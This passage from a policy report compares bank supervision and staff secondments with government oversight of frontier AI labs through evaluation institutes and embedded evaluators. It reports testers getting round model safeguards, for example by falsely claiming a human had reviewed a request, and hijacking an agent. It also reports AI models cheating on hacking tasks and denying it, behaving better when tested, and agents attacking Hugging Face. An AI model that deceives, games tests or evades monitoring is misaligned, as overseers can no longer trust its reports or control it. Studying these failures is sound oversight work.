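The New York Fed's teams used to work in separate offices inside the banks, where they could easily reach senior managers and internal computer systems. They spent about 90 per cent of their hours there in the ten years before 2014, and about 55 per cent in 2014. By then the New York Fed was moving them back to its own offices permanently. Eisenbach and colleagues explain that staff could now use the banks' systems remotely, and that the New York Fed wanted them to share more with colleagues who supervised other banks and to stay independent. Fortune's *Federal Reserve Rethinks How it Monitors Banks, Yet Again* links the move to embarrassments such as the dispute over Carmen Segarra, an examiner posted to Goldman Sachs.

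Other supervisors have made different choices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered US banks, has kept examiners on site at the largest ones, even though international regulators it had asked for advice recommended moving them out, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. British supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

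The argument that supervisors don't need to be based at a company depends on what they have to inspect. A nuclear inspector has to look at pumps and pipes, but a bank's risks are mostly in its records, which a supervisor can read from anywhere. On this view, supervisors need the power to demand any information and enough people who know the company well. AI labs are more like banks in this respect. Supervisors might need to visit a lab only to examine a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a copy on a government computer would give thieves a second target.

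Beyhaghi and colleagues provide some evidence against this. Examiners' ratings were 0.027 of a grade closer to the model's prediction when they worked off-site, or about 12 per cent of the average gap, and 0.033 closer when their office was more than 50 miles from the bank. When examiners were both distant and off-site, their ratings were closer by about a third of the average gap. This suggests that examiners learned less when they were further away. Beyhaghi and colleagues also cite research by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, who found that banks took more risk after a supervisor's office closed and their examiners were further away.

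These effects are small, and the evidence for visits is weaker than the evidence for distance. Working on-site mattered mainly at privately held banks. Its effect also faded in comparisons of the same bank under different examiners, while the effect of distance persisted. Neither study compared a team inside a bank with an equally large team a few streets away, which was the choice the New York Fed faced.

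The best argument for placing supervisors inside an AI lab is that much of what matters there is not in the records. Anthropic's staff survey and the missed warning at OpenAI are both examples. A supervisor working remotely would have needed to know which document to request from OpenAI. One who regularly had lunch with both the team that noticed the agents' behaviour and the people who handled the outage might have connected the two. Labs may also refuse to let their most sensitive logs leave the building.

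A team that spent two or three days a week at the lab, and the rest with colleagues who watch other labs, would get most of the benefit of both without needing a permanent desk at the lab. The New York Fed's teams divided their time in roughly this way in 2014, though only because they were moving out of the banks' offices.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value as interest rates rose. In March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold some of them at a loss, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic Bank about seven weeks after that.

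The Fed's supervisors had foreseen much of this. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review by staff who had not been responsible for the bank. He reported that SVB had 31 open demands for correction when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet according to Correia and colleagues, its overall rating was still 2, or "satisfactory".

According to The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, Barr's review and a later one by the Fed's inspector general both blamed the bank's managers, who had chased growth and for a time had no chief risk officer. Barr's review also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it fix its problems quickly. It partly blamed a 2018 law that weakened the rules for mid-sized banks and encouraged a "less assertive" style of supervision.

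The inspector general put more weight on staffing. A 2019 Fed rule exempted banks with assets between $50 billion and $100 billion from many of the stricter requirements. SVB was in this group, and it had too few examiners, who had not been trained to supervise banks of its size. The bank passed $100 billion at the end of 2020, but the stricter requirements did not apply until June 2021. The Fed then assigned new examiners to SVB, and the inspector general thought the Fed handled the change badly. A regulator that assigned staff to AI labs based on their size the year before could easily have the same problems.

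Tarullo doubts that the 2018 law is enough to explain the supervisory failures at the three banks, because they went on for several years under agency leaders appointed by presidents of both parties. He suspects the deeper problem is that senior officials find it hard to tell whether examiners are doing good work, so they add procedures that discourage examiners from using the judgement supervision depends on. This seems to fit SVB's record, where examiners wrote 31 separate demands but nobody concluded that the bank as a whole was in danger. Tarullo also cautions against reading too much into three cases. He argues that the purpose of supervision is so vague that people can blame supervision for almost any bank failure.

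The explanations are compatible, and the staffing problems probably made all the others worse. At both SVB and Davis-Besse, supervisors had access and had written down many of the symptoms, but they let the company respond slowly. The Fed's supervisors had more power than a resident inspector, which makes their delay harder to excuse.

### Fewer supervisors since 2025

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, announced in October 2025 that the Fed would cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent. The Fed says it wants to focus on risks that could cause a bank to fail. The following month, it published principles telling examiners to prioritise material financial risks and spend less effort on processes and documentation. Bowman has also dropped "reputational risk", the danger that a bank's customers or conduct will damage its standing, from supervision. She argues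 that supervisors had used it to penalise banks for serving legal businesses.

The American Prospect's article, from a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, calls this a refusal to learn from the 2023 bank failures. It notes that the Fed's own inspector general had found too few examiners at SVB, and it defends treating reputational risk as a warning sign because SVB depended heavily on venture capital and Signature on cryptocurrency firms. Bowman has hired a consulting firm to review SVB's failure again. Three senators have objected, noting that she voted for the 2019 rule that eased requirements for banks of SVB's size.

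Bowman has a point about paperwork, and Tarullo, who is not her ally, agrees that attempts to systematise supervision can burden banks with unnecessary demands and make supervision less effective. But supervisors can set better priorities without cutting staff. SVB's examiners needed to spend more time on interest rates and deposits, and cutting their number would not have freed up that time. Tarullo expects supervision to fail if its leaders sharply cut its resources or stop examiners from dealing with problems that have not yet caused losses. The thrift experiment also suggests that banks take more risks when they lose their supervisors, though a 30 per cent cut is much milder than what happened in Little Rock.

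Tarullo thinks AI may eventually be the best hope for improving supervision, partly because banks increasingly use it to manage their own risks. It could help a smaller staff get through the reports that nobody has time to read. But Bowman has also reportedly sidelined examiners, or taken them off their assignments, after banks complained about them, according to The American Prospect, which cites the Wall Street Journal. AI would not help with that problem. If that is right, it may do more harm than the staff cuts, because most of a supervisor's demands have no legal force and work only as long as the bank believes the Fed will back the person who made them.

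## Secondment and staff exchange between companies and government

Governments mainly use secondment to borrow staff with skills they cannot hire, not to inspect companies. Those staff eventually return to their employers, so a company may also learn a good deal about the officials who oversee it.

Loans can run in either direction between a company and the government. The government can also hire somebody from industry for a fixed term, expecting them to go back afterwards. The terms of these three arrangements vary, but these are typical:

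| | Official lent to a company | Company employee lent to government | Fixed-term hire from industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government | The company, the government or both | The government, though company shares may keep vesting |
| Who directs the work | The company's managers | Officials | Officials |
| What the person may see | Whatever the company chooses to show | What the project requires, sometimes without other companies' secrets | What the post requires, except matters affecting the old employer |
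| What knowledge moves | How the company works | Technical skill and knowledge of the industry | Technical skill and knowledge of the industry |
| What goes back | An official who understands the company and has friends there | An employee who knows how officials think | An employee who knows how officials think and has held a government post |

Only an official working inside a lab would learn directly what the lab knows about its models. A lab engineer seconded to government already knows it, but normally owes the lab confidentiality. In the summer of 2026, for example, an engineer on loan from OpenAI could have taught a government institute how to search very long agent transcripts, but would probably have broken a contract by mentioning that OpenAI's agents had built a message board.

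### Which loans the law allows

The main American law on staff loans, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, does not cover for-profit companies. It lets federal agencies exchange staff with state and local governments, universities, tribal governments, federally funded research centres and certain "other organizations". The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, requires those other organisations to provide a letter from the tax authorities confirming that they are nonprofits (*Intergovernment Personnel Act*). Google and Anthropic therefore cannot lend staff this way. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR might be able to, if an agency certified that its work was relevant to public management.

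A loan under the act can last two years, and can be extended by two more if both organisations benefit. The organisations negotiate who pays, and either can end the loan at any time. An employee on loan to a federal agency may lead a project but may not rate or discipline federal staff. Federal employees lent to outside organisations must afterwards work for the government for as long as they were away, or repay the costs of the loan other than salary and benefits. GAO found that OPM lacks complete and accurate data on how much agencies use the act.

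The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, can exchange staff with for-profit companies. As of 2021, these loans lasted from three months to two years, and department employees who went to a company then had to work for the department for twice the length of their loan, according to *Trading Places Appendix 1* (2021) by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. Companies could not use federal contracts to recover the salaries of staff they lent. Those staff could not see non-public information of business value, according to the Partnership's *Trading Places Appendix 2* (2021). An AI institute could hardly copy that rule, since much of the information it holds is companies' secrets.

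The defence act for 2026 later made the exchange more attractive to companies by exempting the employees they send from the cooling-off rules that apply to other people leaving federal jobs. The Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as a benefit, because an engineer who returns to a contractor can immediately talk to former colleagues in the department about projects. But CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so it cannot use the exchange.

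A US regulator could use the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies, typically for two years. Most are early in their careers, but OPM also planned to recruit more than 100 managers from partner companies, who take unpaid leave while formally remaining employees. The first partners included OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta and xAI. By November 2026 about 500 engineers were at work, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). FedScoop reported in June that OPM is also interested in sending federal workers to companies, perhaps starting with NASA staff.

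The British government can borrow staff directly from companies, a practice it describes as well established in every department. The department, the employer and the secondee set the terms in an agreement. This arrangement would not prevent a lab from lending an engineer to the UK AI Security Institute.

The European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, is more restrictive. Under its 2008 rules on "seconded national experts", the home employer keeps paying the expert and must normally be a public administration or an international organisation, with an exception for some nonprofit universities and research bodies. The AI Office therefore cannot take an engineer on secondment from a lab under these rules, though it can hire one on a temporary contract.

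### No known loan to an AI institute

There appears to be no public record of a frontier lab lending staff to an AI regulator or evaluation institute, or of one of these bodies lending an official to a lab. Some people have instead moved permanently, such as Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to lead research at the UK institute.

The Tech Force comes closest, since the government planned to take on managers from companies including OpenAI and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). But the programme exists mainly to modernise the government's own technology, and nobody has announced that a lab's manager has gone to CAISI. In late May 2026, FedScoop reported that no manager from any company had started yet.

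The evidence on how such loans would work therefore has to come from other industries.

### The Treasury's borrowed tax advisers

In the early 2010s the UK Treasury borrowed tax specialists from Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PwC, the four largest accountancy firms, to advise on new tax laws. The firms had nearly 9,000 people working on tax in Britain and about 250 specialists in transfer pricing, the prices that parts of a multinational company charge each other. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had 65 such specialists.

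The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises public spending, questioned the firms in January 2013. Its chair, Margaret Hodge, raised the case of a KPMG employee who had been lead policy adviser on tax and innovation while on loan to the Treasury. According to Tax Journal's *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support*, his work included technical advice on the "patent box", a lower tax rate on profits from patented inventions. KPMG later promoted its patent box services in brochures. The committee used this example in its report that April, which the New Statesman (2013) called "damning".

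Hodge called the secondments "a ridiculous conflict of interest" in a statement published in UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013). She argued that advisers went back to their firms knowing where to find loopholes in the new laws and could tell clients how to use them. The committee wanted the Treasury to write a code of conduct for tax advisers that covered these conflicts, under which firms that broke the code could lose government work.

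The Treasury replied that the committee's analysis bore almost no resemblance to reality. It called the idea that government should not work with businesses affected by its policies "totally absurd". Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’* reports the firms' narrower defence. PwC said it gave technical advice only when asked and never decided policy. Deloitte said its secondees had always reported to experienced officials, and KPMG said its secondees did not write legislation.

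The committee had already answered KPMG's point by saying that few MPs are tax experts, so Parliament relies on the people who give technical advice, whoever drafts the law. Jim Harra, a senior HMRC official, admitted that secondees "do go back out with some expertise". He saw no problem as long as the firms advised clients to use the law as Parliament had intended.

In its formal response that June, the UK Government refused to write the code but agreed that conflicts needed safeguards, which it said the existing three-party agreement already provided. Secondees had to keep official information confidential and tell Treasury managers immediately about any possible conflict. Anyone who broke the agreement risked disciplinary action and, in some circumstances, prosecution or a lawsuit.

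Two years later the Treasury disclosed that it had borrowed only eight people from the four firms between 2012 and 2014. Deloitte and PwC each lent three, and KPMG and EY each lent one. Taxation's *Treasury figures cast doubt on PAC claims* (2015) treated this as evidence against the committee's claims. But the number of secondees is a poor measure of influence, because even one adviser can be influential when only a handful of people understand the relevant law.

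The evidence of harm was thin, though. The committee itself referred only to "what look like cases" of advisers helping clients to avoid tax under laws they had worked on. The firms' claim that their people had improved the legislation is just as hard to check. The case does show that the safeguards dealt with a different problem from the one Hodge raised. A confidentiality agreement can stop an adviser from passing on a document, but the adviser still knows how the law works and why officials wrote it that way.

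A secondee's inside knowledge would matter more in AI than in tax. Once a tax law is public, every accountant can study it, and the secondee's advantage shrinks. An institute that tests AI models has to keep many of its tests secret, because a lab could otherwise train a model to pass them. An engineer who had spent a year there would know what the testers look for and what they tend to miss, and that knowledge would stay useful until the institute changed its methods. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes lending lab staff to committees that write audit rules for an industry-funded regulator, which would create the same problem.

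### A year at an institute with unvested shares

The accountants' firms had an interest in tax law because it affected their clients. A lab engineer would often have a personal financial stake as well, since AI companies pay staff partly in shares.

Suppose an engineer takes a year of unpaid leave from a frontier lab to work at CAISI. Thirteen months earlier, the lab awarded her shares that vest (become hers) in equal quarterly instalments over three years, as long as it still employs her. The award is worth $600,000 at the current price. A third has vested by the time she starts, and she has kept those shares. Another third will vest during her year in government. Those shares are worth $200,000, more than the top Tech Force salary of $195,000 given in Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025).

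Section 209, a federal criminal law, forbids outside payment for government work. In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, decided that an employee's company shares can generally keep vesting while she is on leave to work in government. The office reasoned in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that the company had awarded the shares for earlier work and would let them vest during other kinds of leave too. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), had wanted this result. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) argued that almost anyone worth recruiting from industry has unvested shares, and that making them give up the shares would be unworkable.

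The opinion assumes a large, publicly traded company with a wide range of business and does not address start-ups, so it fits Google better than a company that mostly sells AI models. The office also warned that new shares awarded during the loan, or a special award made around the time a company nominates someone, could be illegal.

Another law, section 208, is harder to satisfy. It bars the engineer from official matters in which she, or an organisation she is connected with, has a financial interest. The office did not work out how this would apply. OPM had asked it to assume that Tech Force members would recuse themselves from "any matter affecting their origin company".

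Recusal would keep the engineer away from tests of her own lab's models, negotiations over its access agreement and any investigation of it. This protects the institute but wastes much of the benefit of the secondment, because she understands her lab's models best.

It is less clear what she should do about her lab's competitors. If the institute finds a dangerous flaw in a rival's model, her lab may gain customers, and a 5 per cent rise in its share price would add $30,000 to the value of her award. There are so few companies at the frontier that a serious finding about one could easily affect the others, so a strict reading of the recusal rule would leave her with very little to do, while a loose one would let her judge her employer's competitors and see their secrets.

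A lab employee seconded to government might also help design a test that every lab will face, and unintentionally give more weight to the dangers her own lab handles well. A recusal form would not catch this, and recusal would not stop her from overhearing colleagues in a small office.

OPM also told the Justice Department that Tech Force members would work on discrete technical projects and would not make policy. Kupor told Fortune (2026) that people from industry would not make purchasing decisions. Those rules might be enough for somebody rebuilding a benefits website, but at an AI institute, a secondee could help or harm a lab most through the technical work. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in those years.

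Selling the shares would only partly solve this. The engineer can sell the $200,000 worth that has vested. She does not yet own the rest, so she would have to give it up or ask the lab to pay it out early, which the law allows in some circumstances.

If she gave up everything, a bad result for a rival would no longer make her richer. But she would still be the lab's employee, so section 208 would still bar her from working on matters in which it has a financial interest. She would also return to managers who decide her pay and could award her new shares in her first week back. To remove the conflict entirely, she would have to resign without a promise of getting her job back, which would end the secondment.

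### What institutes and labs pay

Few people would accept those terms for a government salary. Tech Force jobs pay between $135,000 and $195,000. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. That year Anthropic advertised many research engineering posts at more than $300,000 before shares. These advertisements are more than a year old and the figures may have changed, but the gap was large even without the shares. Independent evaluators fall in between. A nonprofit such as METR is not bound by civil service pay scales, but it has no shares to offer.

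One way round the pay gap is for the lab to keep paying the expert's salary. The institute would get an expert it could not otherwise afford, but the expert would depend on the lab for a salary as well as for shares. The defence exchange also left the salary to the company, but in 2021 it accepted only people earning up to $172,500. A similar limit would exclude most of the researchers an AI institute would want.

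If an American institute mainly needs technical skill, it would probably do better to borrow staff from a university or a nonprofit evaluator. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows this for organisations that qualify, and the institute can pay the full cost. A researcher from METR would know less about any one lab than one of its own engineers, but could work on all the labs, provided the researcher held no shares in them. METR's dependence on the labs' consent would still be a conflict of interest.

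## Government evaluation institutes and their access agreements with labs

A government that employs its own AI specialists can ask a lab for access to a model and test it from its own offices, without posting staff to the lab or borrowing the lab's engineers. The United Kingdom and the United States both do this through evaluation institutes. Neither institute is a regulator, so each can test only publicly available models and whatever else the labs agree to provide.

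In many of the tests, testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. They might set it hacking challenges, ask it for help growing a virus, or try to get round its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests). They can run the same tests on several companies' unreleased models and compare the results. A lab can rarely do that, because its competitors have little reason to show it a model before launch.

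### How the institutes began

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. That month Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. Governments and companies at the summit supported testing models before release but made no binding commitment. The next government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to emphasise crime and national security.

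The AI Security Institute is part of the UK's science department. It has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it also lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind among its recent work.

The United States set up its own institute at about the same time, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the administration's priorities. The American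 agreements cover these five companies but not Meta, which also builds frontier models.

### Had the labs promised Britain early access?

In April 2024 Politico reported that the labs were not giving the British institute the access Sunak had talked about. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models, and people close to the matter said neither had let the institute test them. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also without testing by the institute. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release.

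Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and said the company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not go through burdensome procedures in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. At the time, the American institute had not announced an agreement with any lab.

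The dispute probably arose more because the promise was vague than because the labs broke it. Sunak's phrase, "early or priority access", could describe quick access to a model already on sale, and Meta was not one of the three companies he named. Britain could not have enforced a clear promise either. The Financial Times had reported in February that the labs also wanted to know how long the tests would take and what feedback they would get. By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic were letting both institutes test their models before release.

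### The terms, from delivery to exit

NIST announced its agreements in press releases that give only some of the terms. News reports and the labs' own accounts help fill in the rest.

Under the 2024 agreements, the American institute was to receive access to major new models before and after release. The 2026 agreements also cover both periods, along with joint research. NIST has not said how many days' notice a lab must give, or whether testers receive a model's weights or only a connection to the model. A connection is enough for most tests and keeps the weights at the lab.

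NIST says that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards for testing. If a model with its safeguards in place refuses to explain how to make a virus more infectious, it may lack the knowledge, or the safeguards may be blocking knowledge that a clever user could still extract. Testers therefore need the unprotected version to find out what the model can do, and the protected version to find out how easily someone could get around the safeguards.

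NIST's announcement does not mention the model's chain of thought. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the British institute "helpful-only" versions of its models and the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. Reading a monitor's reasoning helps testers find what the monitor misses, but it doesn't show them the tested model's own chain of thought. METR stated in its pilot report that it could read raw chains of thought, so a nonprofit has published better terms on this point than the US government.

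Testers mostly work on government systems, and the American agreements support testing in classified settings. This gives a state an advantage over any private evaluator. To check whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, testers need to know the right answers, which are secret, and the lab may not be allowed to see the questions.

The institutes and the labs usually both see the test results. In 2024 the two institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model they had tested. In the United States, staff from other agencies may join the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts.

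The published terms don't say what the institutes may tell the public. The institutes issued joint reports in 2024, and the British one still publishes some of its findings. But *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that the American centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models not yet released. Without the full terms, outsiders can't tell whether the labs, the centre's managers or the White House have kept the results private.

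NIST's announcement also omits how either side can leave. A lab doesn't need to cancel a voluntary agreement, because it can release its next model without sending it to the testers, as Anthropic did with the British institute in September 2026.

### What the tests found

The institutes first tested models together in late 2024. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. Both sets of tests covered biology, hacking and software development.

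The American testers gave o1 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model they had tried, and it solved some cryptography problems that none of the others had. When they tested Claude, they also tried to get round its safeguards, and succeeded in most cases. Anthropic released the model anyway. Researchers had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models, but the release shows that a bad test result could not force a lab to do much.

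These first results told the governments little that they could not have found out soon afterwards, because anyone could have run the public hacking challenges on o1 once it was on sale. The institutes also warned that they had limited time and resources, and that longer tests might have changed their conclusions.

By 2025 the institutes were finding problems that the labs had missed. In July, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time, and let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards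 against biological misuse.

Anthropic gave a similar account that September. Government testers had fooled an early version of its filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a request. They also found a way to disguise harmful conversations on almost any subject. Anthropic said this led it to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to describe and had reason to look cooperative. But the accounts are fairly convincing because they describe specific mistakes that the companies could have kept quiet about. They also show that an institute can discover things before a lab does and tell the lab, as well as learn what the lab already knows.

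The British institute's more recent findings are about how models behave when they work on their own. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the institute reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it had tested cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In August it reported on fake identities and deceptive emails. These findings resemble what METR found in OpenAI's transcripts that summer, but the institute reached them without entering OpenAI's offices. However, it published them after the attack on Hugging Face, so they could not have served as a warning.

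### The White House takes over

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking. The Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling earlier AI safety rules, but it now wanted to see new models before their release. CAISI was in no condition to lead this work. Officials hired a new director in April and dismissed him within days. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the other staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis and could not talk to other agencies.

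President Trump signed an executive order on government review of AI models on 2 June. He had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but held off because he feared it would make American companies less competitive, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

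Under the order, developers can offer certain advanced models to a group of federal agencies before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, runs classified tests of the models (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it creates no requirement for a licence or advance permission, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

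The White House settled the details of the tests in August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The tests measure hacking ability, but an official would not immediately say what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

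Ball argued in June that the scheme was voluntary in name only. The administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, over security fears, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. He wrote that nobody knew what standard a model had to meet, so the government would keep refusing releases until one existed. He was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in faster releases.

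The government could stop a release, but the block was not permanent. Officials later restored access to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI released a more powerful model, Astra, in early September. The government also had leverage from outside the testing scheme. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models through an export ban after raising concerns that users could get round their safeguards. A company that knows the government can ban its exports may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

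Several parts of the US government now share access to unreleased models. CAISI still has its agreements with the five companies, and the NSA runs the classified tests. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has told labs whom they may show their models to. In October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). He had also ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

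Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent director. Critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but if the centre publishes nothing, the public can't check.

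The change also gives security agencies more of the work. They know a lot about hacking, and the government has few other people who can run classified tests. But the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so it may have its own uses for a model that is good at finding flaws. The tests described so far also cover only hacking, and an agency focused on that would have less reason to ask whether a model deceives its developers.

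### Britain loses access for a few weeks

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a new version of its restricted model, only to American organisations. The company broke with its recent practice by not submitting the model to the British institute for testing. Jones also reports that the institute did test OpenAI's Astra that week.

Later that month Politico revealed that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". That policy is hard to reconcile with Britain's test of Astra, unless the Americans had already finished their own test of it. The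 request became public just after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The administration dropped the request in October, the Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. The Telegraph said that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But he also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

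The labs were reluctant in 2024, but by 2026 Anthropic had been cooperating with the institute for about two years, and the obstacle was interference by another government. An access agreement between Britain and a lab can't prevent such interference, however well it is drafted. A British law requiring access might not be enough either, if American export rules forbade the lab to comply. Most countries have no frontier lab of their own and are in a weaker position than Britain, which has Google DeepMind's headquarters in London and a close alliance with the United States.

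### What distance costs

The British institute is a good argument for doing this work inside government. In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball says he would prefer private auditors licensed by the state, because agencies can't match the labs' pay, buy computing power quickly or keep up with the technology. These are real handicaps. Yet the institute has hired people who find flaws that the labs' own engineers had missed, and it publishes results that embarrass the companies it depends on. The American centre has also done good technical work, but on $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Its recent problems seem to have more to do with money and politics than with government testing itself.

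Distance from the labs also has advantages. The testers work for the state, share offices with other civil servants, and see models from several companies. They are still not fully independent, because a lab that dislikes a report can be slower to send its next model. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) criticises CAISI for calling itself the industry's "primary point of contact" and argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The labs' decision to fix flaws in 2025 partly answers this criticism, because nobody could have forced them to accept the findings. But those fixes required little of the labs, and they would have much more reason to resist a finding that meant delaying a launch for three months.

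Time is another limit. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together released at least five models in about three weeks. If each model had a 30-day review, all five reviews would have overlapped, and CAISI also has agreements with three other companies. Some behaviour may also take longer than 30 days to appear. The Hugging Face attack developed over two months among hundreds of agents, so a short test with a few copies of the model could easily have found nothing like it.

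A legal duty to submit models would not solve this by itself. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the centre could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Underfunding the centre would therefore weaken the requirement. Anthropic proposed a stricter system the same month, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests. The tests would then have consequences, but having enough testers would matter more, because a slow or mistaken review could keep a safe model off the market.

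An institute's biggest limitation is that it sees the model but very little of the lab. CAISI has evaluated some unreleased models, and OpenAI could have sent it the ones that went on to attack Hugging Face. Testers might then have noticed that the models cheated and looked for ways around their restrictions. But because they would have been testing copies on their own computers, they could not have seen the gap in OpenAI's monitoring or the failure to pass on the warning.

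Some critics say that testing a finished model comes too late, because the dangerous period starts while the lab is still training the model and using it internally. An institute could partly address this by asking labs for earlier versions and for their monitoring records. The published agreements require neither. The European Commission can demand some of this by law, but the British and American institutes have to ask. They would also need someone who knew the lab well enough to ask for the right thing. Their testers are unlikely to know a lab that well, because they see its model for a few weeks before moving on to another company's.

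## Independent evaluators working inside AI labs

In the autumn of 2026, independent evaluators began working inside frontier labs, where they have access to training runs, internal tests and some of the staff as well as the models. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models deceive their developers or work against them. It argued for these placements in September and had one at OpenAI by November.

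### The case against testing only the finished model

Until recently, labs often gave outside testers only a model's final checkpoint, the saved copy that was about to be released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a lab is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, the model might start a rogue deployment inside the company or interfere with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to strange behaviour. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, so they may behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

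The attack on Hugging Face supports much of this. No release was planned, so OpenAI would have had no final checkpoint to send to anyone. Testing the models elsewhere also would not have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

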